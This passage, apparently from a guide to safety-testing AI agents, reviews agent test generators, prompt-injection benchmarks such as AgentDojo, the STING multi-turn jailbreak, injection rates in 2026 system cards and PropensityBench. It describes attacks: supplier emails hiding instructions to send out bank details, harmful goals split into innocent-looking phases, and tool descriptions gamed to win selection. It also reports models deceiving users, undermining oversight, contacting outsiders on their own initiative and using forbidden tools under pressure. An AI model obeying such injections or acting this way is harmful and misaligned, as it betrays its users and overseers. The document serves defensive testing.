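In the Email environment, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SafeAudit's uncovered rate was 56.4%, compared with 31.8% when a model received the same tools and simply listed possible failures in one step. The paper attributes this gap to working through workflows, but some of it may come from a difference in the prompts. SafeAudit's prompt tells the generator to maximise resistance to rules and to discard patterns that simple rules would block. This instruction asks for what the uncovered rate rewards, and the simpler method's prompt does not include it. The researchers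 could have tested the instruction's effect by giving it to both generators.

The size of the gap also depends on the judge. The main results use a small model trained to label agent behaviour, which its developers report to be 91.5% accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, SafeAudit's Email rate fell to 45.8% and the simpler method's rose to 33.6%, which halved the gap. SafeAudit still did better in all four environments where the researchers compared the judges. The judge must label a case unsafe in every round for it to remain, which reduces the effect of random mistakes. But if a judge consistently misreads one kind of case, those errors could account for much of a rate as low as GPT-5's.

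The order of the rules also affects the rate. Over three random orders, the rate had a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points, depending on the environment. A lead of 25 points is well outside that range, but a lead of three or four points could be due to the order alone.

As with an emulator told to produce difficult cases, these percentages don't estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use. Some of the generated cases go beyond honest confusion because the prompt allows phishing that imitates an internal sender and calls for requests implying that someone has already done the checking. A developer who measured a 10% rate for the accounts assistant would know that about one in ten generated cases deserves attention, but not how often the assistant mishandles real invoices.

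Chen and colleagues also find that the uncovered rate rises and then flattens as they generate more cases, from 10 to 100. They interpret this as the generator approaching wider coverage. That is hard to accept, because the rate is a proportion and can level off whether new cases reveal different failures or repeat old ones. Even a count of distinct failures could flatten merely because the generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases. To check for this, a tester could run a second generator, or ask people who know the work, and see whether they find failures that the first one missed.

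### Varying the tool sequences

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts from harms, whereas SafeAudit starts from workflows. Its generator takes a broad category of harm, such as loss of property, and lists concrete outcomes that the agent's tools could produce. For the accounts assistant, one outcome would be paying an invoice twice. The generator then writes several tests for each outcome, one at a time. It is given the tests it has already written, and each new test must use a different sequence of tools or a different source of danger.

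The researchers built 16 agents from 123 tools and generated 30 tests for each agent in each of four risk categories, for a total of 1,920. Each set of 30 contained an average of 28.4 distinct tool sequences. The average fell to 18.3 when the researchers withheld the generator's earlier tests, and to 15.6 when they also withheld the list of outcomes. Because the number of tests stayed the same, this is good evidence that showing a generator its earlier tests reduces repetition.

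The comparison with Agent-SafetyBench is weaker. That benchmark averaged 5.8 distinct sequences, but it had only 429 tests. When Zhou and colleagues cut their set to the same size, its average fell to 6.6. Most of the apparent advantage came from having more tests, although being able to produce them easily for any tool set is still useful.

These counts describe the sequences each test was written to produce, which agents don't always follow. In a check on GPT-5-mini, 63.5% of the expected sequences occurred in full. In the Carrow Freight scenario, for example, the assistant might read the ledger first in a test written for it to go straight to payment.

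Zhou and colleagues compared their model judge with human labels on 100 runs, and the two agreed on 94. About half of their tests contain hostile material in the environment, and in many others the user asks for something harmful. A further stage rewrites failed tests as more persuasive attacks. The method therefore focuses less than SafeAudit on honest users whose requests go wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested a version of SIRAJ that had a higher uncovered rate than SafeAudit in 5 of the 36 combinations, which contradicts their statement that SafeAudit was consistently highest. Their version wrote one test per outcome without reference to earlier tests, so it appears to leave out the step that made SIRAJ's tests varied. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the original method would have compared.

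### Agents that test other agents

The tests described so far are fixed once the generator has written them, but an auditing agent can change its approach as the conversation develops. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of this kind. A person writes a short description of a situation. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tools and their results, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as whether the tested model deceived the user.

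In a trial with 111 descriptions and 14 models, Petri produced examples of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and help with misuse. Some models also reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders when they had powerful tools and instructions to act independently. They occasionally did so even when the documents stated that the activity was harmless, such as a company releasing clean water into the ocean. Models that were expected to report to a user usually told the user rather than outsiders.

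The accounts assistant can send mail to anyone, so a tester could give it two legitimate invoices that look odd, ask it to summarise the month's spending, and see whether it emails someone outside the company. A list of ordinary payment workflows might never include this behaviour. The test becomes more important if the company later runs the assistant overnight without a user.

Petri starts from a developer's tool set only if the description it is given specifies the tools. According to Anthropic, it works best with concrete instructions, because models in 2025 were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch but good at producing variations. This is a reason to be cautious about SafeAudit and SIRAJ, which rely on a model to invent the situations. Their fixed structure may partly compensate, and newer models may be better at inventing, but neither method's diversity score measures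 whether a real user would write the request.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 descriptions and tried to make the situations more realistic, partly by placing opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and among routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but researchers who read the transcripts found that some models had missed the opportunity. The same could happen with Hollis if the assistant opens only one reminder and never sees that there are two suppliers. That run would test whether the assistant looks far enough, but not whether it asks when it knows of both. A tester should record how many runs reached the intended choice as well as how many ended badly.

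Anthropic also notes that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many of the descriptions could plausibly produce the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. SafeAudit's uncovered rate has the same limitation.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring one behaviour. The developer describes the behaviour, and a model works out what would count as an instance, then writes many scenarios. An agent simulates the user and the tools in each one. A judge scores each run from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share of runs that score at least 7.

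To validate Bloom, the researchers used system prompts to give models ten unusual habits. Bloom could tell the altered models from the unaltered ones for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. These results are encouraging, but habits planted by a system prompt may be easier to detect than an occasional failure to open a ledger.

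The model that runs the scenarios can change the result. In one test, a model was deliberately altered to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The altered and unaltered models' scores differed by about one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six when other models did. An agent may therefore find no problem because it is poor at testing for that behaviour.

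Bloom could estimate how often the accounts assistant pays without opening the ledger, using a hundred requests that nobody at the company had to write. The estimate would be an average over Bloom's scenarios, in which the agent playing the user keeps trying to produce the behaviour until it succeeds or runs out of turns, so ordinary users would probably see it less often. Gupta and colleagues also advise against using Bloom for questions with an objectively correct answer, such as whether a task was completed. Those questions include whether the assistant paid into the right account.

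Petri and Bloom both simulate tool results by default, so they have the weaknesses of emulators described earlier. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Petri 3.0 added a component called Dish in May, when the non-profit Meridian Labs took over its development. Dish reduces the problem for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI by running audits inside their own harnesses, with their real system prompts and tools. A developer with a custom assistant would have to build a connection to its harness separately, or take the scenarios from a generator and run them in the company's sandbox.

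People remain a good source of scenarios. Anthropic recommends studying real incidents and discussing ideas with colleagues. A generator given only five tool descriptions has no information that one supplier numbers its credit notes like invoices, or that the ledger is a day behind after a bank holiday. A bookkeeper who has worked at the company for ten years probably knows both facts and could write the two scenarios in an afternoon.

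## Tests with hostile users and hostile content

A bookkeeper's scenarios come from ordinary work, where staff and suppliers mean no harm, so the accounts assistant also needs tests in which someone does. That person may be a hostile user, such as an employee who wants the assistant to pay a friend's account. It may also be an outsider who never talks to the assistant but writes instructions into an email, hoping that `read_mail` will pass them to the model. Hiding an instruction in content that an agent reads, to redirect its actions, is called *prompt injection*.

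These two attackers need separate tests because the correct behaviour differs. The assistant should refuse the employee, but when it reads the outsider's email, it should ignore the instruction and finish the honest user's task, so stopping work would be a failure too. Published figures sometimes cover both attacks under the name "prompt injection". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, calls it "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions and "indirect" when the instructions are in third-party content.

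### How AgentDojo tests prompt injection

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test design that researchers still use. It simulates four environments, which are office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each environment has *user tasks*, which are honest requests, and *injection tasks*, which are an attacker's goals. The attacker's text goes into marked places in the data that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. After the run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

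The researchers pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment. Banking has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The total is

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629.$$

The results give three scores:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker.
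- The *targeted attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

As with SafeAudit's results, a low attack success rate can come from limited ability, which probably explains why more capable models tended to be easier to attack in 2024. An attack also counted as successful only if the agent completed every part of it. In one injection task, the agent was told to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the attack success rate was 0%.

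Debenedetti and colleagues use programs to judge the results because an injected instruction might also redirect a model that reads the trajectory. It might redirect a model that emulates tools in the same way. A developer who uses a model to judge other tests should therefore still use a program to decide whether an injection succeeded.

### An injection test for the accounts assistant

The Brandt Paper scenario needs few changes to test hostile content. The user still asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice. The tester edits the October message to include an instruction to email the supplier's bank details to an outside address, as if an attacker had broken into the supplier's mail account. The assistant can carry out this instruction with `read_ledger` and `send_mail`. It has to open the message to do its job, so it will encounter the attack in most runs.

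One program checks the payments, as in the original scenario, and the other checks the outbox for the bank details, so each run has one of four results.

| Invoice paid correctly | Bank details sent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The assistant ignored the instruction |
| Yes | Yes | The attack worked, and the user sees only a paid invoice |
| No | No | The attack failed but may have disrupted the work |
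| No | Yes | The attacker's goal displaced the user's |

The tester should also search the log for attempts that the harness blocked. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models and scored attacks using both the tool calls and the final state.

Further runs help to interpret the result. In one set, the tester removes the attacker's instruction to measure how often the assistant pays correctly without an attack. In another, the user directly asks the assistant to do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) says that AgentDojo includes this check to establish whether the agent can achieve the goal under the best conditions. If the assistant can't send the details even then, its failure to send them during an attack is weak evidence that it resists injections.

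The third set replaces the attack with a harmless instruction. For example, Brandt Paper might ask customers to confirm by email once they have paid. An assistant that ignores everything in a supplier's message would pass the attack test but miss this request. AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes similar helpful third-party instructions. The developer has to decide which of these instructions the assistant may follow without asking.

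The tester should try several wordings of the attack, because an attack may fail due to poor wording. When Debenedetti and colleagues addressed GPT-4o by another model's name, the attack's success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7%. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by about ten points.

### Hostile users who spread a request over several messages

Tests with hostile users often measure how many harmful requests a model refuses. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 93.75% on 112 harmful computer-use tasks without additional safeguards. But after a refusal, a user can reword the request or split it into parts.

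*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with an automated tester called STING. It used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, one of the three benchmarks in the SafeAudit study, each in four wordings, for a total of 176 test cases.

1. A strategist model invents a harmless-looking persona and divides the goal into phases.
2. An attacker model, writing as that persona, asks the agent to carry out the first phase.
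3. One judge model checks whether the agent refused. If it didn't, another checks whether the phase is complete.
4. The attacker rewords the request or moves to the next phase, depending on the judges' feedback.
5. If ten turns pass without success, STING tries another plan, up to a maximum of ten.

In the paper's example, the goal is to publish a fake video of two politicians as authentic. The persona is a radio host who asks, in phases, for details of a supposed meeting, a still image, an animation and finally a post. The early requests look much less harmful than the full sequence.

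The AgentHarm score measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, based on checks such as whether it used the right tools and arguments. The table gives the average scores in English.

| Model | Single request | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
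| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% |

The scores roughly doubled for three models, while Gemini 3 Flash's increase was small enough to be due to chance. STING spread each request over several messages, but it also had more tries. Its score for each case is the best result from up to ten plans, while the single request had one try. Sending ten differently worded single requests and keeping the best result would probably have produced part of the increase. The table therefore shows what a persistent user can achieve, but not how much of the increase came from spreading a request over several messages.

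The researchers also tested X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack method designed for chatbots, with up to five plans. It scored lower than single requests on all five models, and scored 2.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who used only X-Teaming might have concluded that these agents were much safer than they are.

Adding a safety instruction to Qwen3-Next's system prompt reduced its harmful score under STING by about 37% on average across seven languages, and its score on harmless tasks by about 6%. A filter that screened the user's messages had much less effect, reducing the harmful score by 3.8% in English. This may be because the filter is meant to catch suspicious messages, and STING is designed to make each message look ordinary.

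In a test of the accounts assistant, a simulated employee could ask which suppliers have open invoices, later mention that one has changed banks, and then request a payment to the new account. The grading program only needs to check whether the assistant tried to pay an account that isn't in the ledger.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks is easy to repeat, but it usually gives a lower success rate than a capable attacker would achieve. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that attack text $a$ succeeds in a given scenario. A fixed set of $n$ texts yields the average

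$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i),$$

while an adaptive attacker looks for a text that makes $p(a)$ as large as possible. No average can exceed the largest value in the set, and the attacker can also write texts that aren't in it. Fixed attacks lose force over time as well, because developers train models and tune filters against the attacks they know.

Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences tested on AgentDojo, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers had large computing budgets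 and chose the method most likely to work against each defence, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an average criminal would achieve.

The number of attempts matters too. Talokar and colleagues let $S$ be the number of the first plan that succeeds, and define the discovery function and its sum over the whole budget:

$$\mathrm{Dis}(s) = \Pr(S \le s), \qquad \mathrm{RMJD} = \sum_{s=1}^{10} \mathrm{Dis}(s).$$

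RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Suppose an attacker tries up to ten plans per test case and breaks each of two agents in half of the cases. If every success against the first agent comes on the first plan, its RMJD is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If every success against the second comes on the tenth plan, its RMJD is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The success rate after ten plans would make the two agents look equally safe, although the second takes far more work to break.

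### Injection rates in 2026 system cards

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now contain many injection results. The table shows results from the cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan, a security company, collected the attacks in the first four rows from public competitions. The last column gives either the chance that at least one of the allowed attempts succeeds or the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

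| Test | Model | Added safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | Off | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown (public version) | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | On | 15 | Not stated | 8.5% |
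| Coding | Claude Opus 5 | Off | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5 | On | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer's screen | Claude Opus 5 | Off | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Controlling a computer's screen | Claude Opus 5 | On | 200 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | Claude Opus 5 | Off | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Web browser | Claude Opus 5 | On | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The Opus 5 figures are for the model with reasoning switched on. In the coding and screen-control tests, the safeguard consists of probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test also uses a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

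Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, because the attack sets and safeguards differ. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both cards, scored 20.0% on one set and 27.0% on the other. In June, VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents and also found differences that make a quick comparison unreliable.

The per-attempt rates also don't show how unevenly the successes are spread, which matters because an attacker who finds a weak spot has little reason to try anything else. In the screen-control test without safeguards, the 0.54% success rate came from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario.

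Several of these tests are also less adaptive than they may appear. The Gray Swan attacks are a fixed set, so a success "within 15 attempts" doesn't mean that someone revised an attack after seeing the model's answers. In the coding test, Anthropic tuned the attacker on earlier models before running it on the new ones. If the earlier models included Opus 4.8, whose rate in that test was 7.03%, part of Opus 5's improvement could come from the attacks being better suited to Opus 4.8.

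OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in internal tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the Gray Swan result is better evidence of how Astra handles attacks from other sources.

*The Decoder*'s headline "Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection" draws on a test in which attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios with safeguards on. Ten attempts per scenario are too few to support that conclusion, especially as Anthropic doesn't state whether the attackers adapted to the safeguards. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios.

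Test results for one kind of tool don't show how safe a model is with another. VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted every attack in a coding test, but when it controlled a computer's screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, an attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Worst-case and average rates

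Researchers disagree about which rate matters. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker. Anthropic also uses adaptive attacks, but describes its attacker as deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact deployment, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that these rates aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

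The expected number of successful attacks in ordinary use is

$$N \times q \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of messages the agent reads, $q$ is the share that contain an injection, and $s$ is the chance that an injection succeeds. Attack tests measure only $s$. Suppose the accounts assistant reads 2,000 messages a month, one in 10,000 contains an injection, and $s$ is 0.2%. The company should then expect 0.0004 successful attacks a month, or about one in 200 years.

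Now suppose someone sets out to rob this company and finds a wording that works 7.5% of the time. After 20 emails, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.925^{20}$, or about 79%. The low average doesn't protect the company against this person. We also can't use the 79% to estimate how often an ordinary email will cause trouble.

Average rates matter more to a company whose agent has many users. Anthropic notes that text planted on one public web page can reach any agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it and the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, it will redirect about 20 of them.

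The worst case should determine whether the accounts assistant may pay invoices without a person's approval. Anyone can send the company mail, a sender loses almost nothing if an attempt fails, and the company may be unable to recover the money. An attacker could also practise on the same model with similar tools. If adaptive testing finds even one reliable attack, the developer should require approval or change the design so that injected instructions can't cause a payment.

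A test should include as many attempts as a real attacker is likely to make. Staff have named accounts and the company keeps logs, so a dishonest employee may risk only a few conversations. Tests of a public customer-service agent should include many more attempts, because anonymous users can keep trying.

A fixed set of attacks is adequate for choosing between two versions of a model if both are tested with the same attacks and the same safeguards. If the new version does clearly worse, the developer has a reason to delay the upgrade. If both score near zero, the test no longer shows a difference between them. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests for this reason.

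Average rates in ordinary use are the right basis for deciding whether a filter is worth its false alarms and how many people the company needs to review blocked payments. Those rates can't be measured with attack tests and have to be estimated from records of real use.

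## Changing one part of the prompt or context at a time

A controlled comparison can help the developer find out what to change, which a count of unsafe runs doesn't show, with or without an attacker. The tester changes one factor, keeps the rest of the scenario and configuration fixed, runs both versions many times, and compares how often the unsafe call appears. If $p_0$ is the probability of an unsafe run before the change and $p_1$ the probability after it, the effect of the change in that scenario is $p_1 - p_0$.

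In the earlier example, the accounts assistant pays invoice 311 again in 6 of 50 runs. The developer adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to check the ledger immediately before every payment, and the mistake then occurs in 1 of 50 new runs. The developer needs more runs to tell whether the sentence helped, because even if it had no effect, seven failures would split at least this unevenly between the two versions of the prompt about one time in nine.

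The tester should alternate between the two versions rather than run one in March and the other in May, because the provider may change something in between. The tester should also record whether the assistant finishes the job, since a prompt that stops every payment would also stop the unsafe ones. Finishing the job doesn't show that the assistant acted safely. According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules*, a November 2026 benchmark recorded 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 runs that otherwise met the requirements for a correct result, or about one in ten.

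### Five factors in the Brandt Paper scenario

The developer controls some factors, such as the wording of limits in the system prompt and the names and descriptions of tools. Others arise during the work, such as an urgent request, a failed call, a long conversation, or a harmful shortcut that the agent could take. Here are five of these factors for the Brandt Paper scenario, where the unsafe call is any payment of invoice 311.

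| Factor | Setting 0 | Setting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the system prompt | "Pay only open invoices" | Adds "Check the ledger immediately before every payment" |
| Description of `read_ledger` | States what the tool returns | Adds "Use before paying" |
| Urgency | The user asks for the latest invoice to be paid | Adds "They'll stop deliveries at noon" |
| Failed call | `read_ledger` works | The first `read_ledger` call returns an error |
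| Conversation length | The request comes first | The request follows 30 messages about other suppliers |

Two settings for each of five factors make $2^5 = 32$ combinations. At 20 runs each, testing all of them takes 640 runs. This is a *full factorial design*. The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the 16 possible settings $z$ of the other four:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{z}\left[p(1, z) - p(0, z)\right].$$

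Every run contributes to the estimate for every factor, so each estimate compares 320 runs with 320 others. The design can also reveal *interactions*, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, the reminder to check the ledger may prevent most mistakes when the ledger works but do little when the first look-up fails.

An approach that needs fewer runs is to test with every factor at setting 0, then change each factor separately while the others stay at 0. This takes six combinations, or 120 runs, but each effect is estimated from only 20 runs per version, and no run combines two changes.

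A different choice of six combinations covers every pair of settings:

| Combination | Limit | Description | Urgency | Failed call | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values (00, 01, 10 and 11). If urgency and a failed look-up together cause the wrong payment, combinations 5 and 6 could show it. But these runs can't reliably measure each factor's effect. The look-up fails in two of the three urgent combinations and in only one of the others, so a higher rate of wrong payments in the urgent runs might come from the failed look-ups. A tester could separate the effects by assuming that no factors interact, but would have no data left to check that assumption.

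The six combinations are therefore good for finding problems. To explain a problem, the tester can test every combination of the two or three factors that seem to matter.

### A factorial experiment on harmful requests

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) used a full factorial design to study when an agent decides to call a tool. They gave seven small open-weight models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a single tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a real page on the subject, and the model had to decide whether to fetch the page without having seen its contents.

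The researchers could split 147 of the requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (explain how to produce it) and a detail (step by step). They tried every combination of replacing the topic with neutral wording, replacing the operation with neutral wording, and removing the detail. The table shows how often the models fetched the page, averaged over the seven models.

| Topic | Operation | Without the detail | With the detail |
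|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Original | Neutral | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Neutral | Original | 74.0% | 70.6% |
| Original | Original | 66.3% | 48.8% |

Including the operation lowers the fetch rate by 12.3, 18.5, 12.7 and 32.8 percentage points across the four settings of the other two parts, the topic and the detail. Its main effect, the average of these four differences, is about 19 points. The main effect of the topic is about 8 points, and that of the detail is about 7.

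The parts of the request interact strongly, which these averages don't show. Adding the detail lowers the rate by about 3 points in three of the four rows and by 17.5 in the last. Someone who started with the neutral request and changed one part at a time would measure drops of 1.5, 12.3 and 3.0 points and might expect a total of about 17, but the actual drop is 37.5. If they started from the full harmful request instead, neutralising the operation would raise the rate by 32.8 points, nearly three times the 12.3-point drop measured from the neutral request. One-at-a-time results therefore apply only near the starting point, so a developer should start from the prompt and situations that the assistant will have in deployment.

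Nawal and colleagues caution that the 19 points don't isolate the effect of harmful meaning. A model generated the altered requests, and replacing a phrase can also change the vocabulary, how natural the sentence sounds, and whether anyone could act on it. The urgency factor above has the same problem, since "They'll stop deliveries at noon" adds words and a threat from a supplier as well as time pressure. If several differently worded urgent requests have the same effect, urgency is a more convincing explanation.

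The study also shows why fewer tool calls may not mean less harm. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven. But when it didn't fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. Its overall rate of harmful answers was 67.2%, the third highest. Similarly, the accounts assistant could stop paying into the old account but tell the user to send the money there.

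In a separate comparison, the researchers added a safety warning to the system prompt and a restriction to the tool's description. The average rate of harmful calls across six models fell from 57.4% to 43.2%, but because the researchers made both changes at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It also shows why a matched baseline is needed. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, a drop of about 16 points. In the main experiment, the same model had a rate of 70.3% without these defences, and using that as the baseline would have reduced the apparent benefit to about 5 points.

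### Tool descriptions

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a tool's description in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They took test cases that each needed a single tool and added a second tool with the same function and arguments but a different description. When they added a sentence to one description calling the tool the most effective and asking the model to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than eleven.

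Faghih and colleagues first had to control for the order of the tools. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. If the edited tool had always come first, the effect of its position would have looked like a large effect of its description, so the researchers ran every case in both orders. Testers who want to separate position from content should do the same with anything whose position is arbitrary, such as the two messages in the Brandt Paper mailbox.

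The effect of an edit can depend on the model. When the researchers added only a statement that a tool was maintained, GPT-4.1 used the edited version nearly five times as often as the original, while Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no preference between the two.

These experiments measure which of two equivalent tools a model picks. The accounts assistant has no two equivalent tools, so the experiments don't show that "Use before paying" would make the assistant open the ledger. They would be more relevant if the company added a second payment tool from an outside supplier, which has a commercial reason to describe its tool favorably. The developer should then test the supplier's description against a plain one.

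### Pressure and a forbidden shortcut

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) studied what agents do when breaking a rule is the only way to finish a task. They built 979 scenarios involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts by an AI system to copy itself or gain resources. They paired each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, which gave 5,874 tasks.

1. The agent gets a task, a safe tool that should complete it, and a harmful tool that would also complete it. The system prompt names the harmful tool, forbids its use and describes the consequences.
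2. The safe tool returns an error every time. The agent also learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so correcting the call won't help.
3. If the agent gives up or uses 12 turns, it receives a message that increases the pressure. There are 12 such messages. Depending on the task, they concern a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, more power for the agent, threats to the agent itself, or weak oversight.
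4. The run ends when the agent calls the harmful tool or all the messages are used up. Any call to the harmful tool counts as a failure.

The researchers also repeated the tests with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool, such as `enable_direct_log_access_mode` instead of `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access`. They kept the tool's function and the warnings the same. The table shows the share of runs with a forbidden call for six of the 12 models and the average for all 12.

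| Model | No pressure messages | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash look almost equally safe in the first column but very different in the second, which a test without pressure would not have shown.

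However, the runs in the first two columns differ in length as well as pressure. A run without pressure messages has at most 12 turns, while a run with them can have 156. During those extra turns, the safe tool keeps failing, the conversation gets longer, and the agent has more chances to make the forbidden call. If an agent had an independent 4% chance of making that call at each of the 13 stages, it would do so at least once in 41% of its runs, even if the messages had no effect.

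Sehwag and colleagues point out that many forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, including more than 90% of GPT-4o's. This suggests that the messages matter, but not necessarily the pressure in them. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the stages and could then act again only when the next message arrived, so a neutral message might have prompted some of the same calls. Sending another group of agents the same number of neutral messages would show how much the pressure adds.

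Comparing the names gives firmer evidence, because the warnings and pressure are the same in both versions. Changing the name raised the average failure rate by 17 percentage points, but the effect ranged from 1 point for Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than 43 for o4-mini. A developer who gives a risky tool a bland name may therefore remove a cue that some models rely on, even if the system prompt explains the danger.

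The researchers describe their method as a stress test rather than an attempt to trick the model. They argue that deadlines and scarce resources are common in real work, and their messages don't adapt to the agent's answers. They expect that adaptive pressure would produce higher failure rates. But the conditions are extreme, because the strongest messages can describe a loss of more than 95% of revenue or come from the board, and the safe tool never recovers. Even the 18.6% average without pressure messages comes from tasks that the agent couldn't complete safely. As with other deliberately difficult tests, the rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

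The artificial set-up could also affect the results if models detect that they are being tested. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic computer scientist who didn't take part in the study, says they sometimes do (Fanatical Futurist, 2025).

A test for the accounts assistant could add a second payment tool that skips the company's checks and tell the assistant never to use it. The tester would make `pay_invoice` fail and compare four versions, combining either neutral or urgent follow-up messages with either `pay_without_checks` or `pay_direct` as the second tool's name. Every version should have the same number of messages. In a fifth version, `pay_invoice` could start working again on the third attempt, as real software often does, to see whether the assistant keeps trying until then.

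### Knowing a rule and following it

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models whether the rules allowed them to use the forbidden tools. The models answered no in more than 99% of cases, including models that used the tools under pressure. Asking the accounts assistant whether it would pay an invoice twice is therefore a poor substitute for running it to see whether it does.

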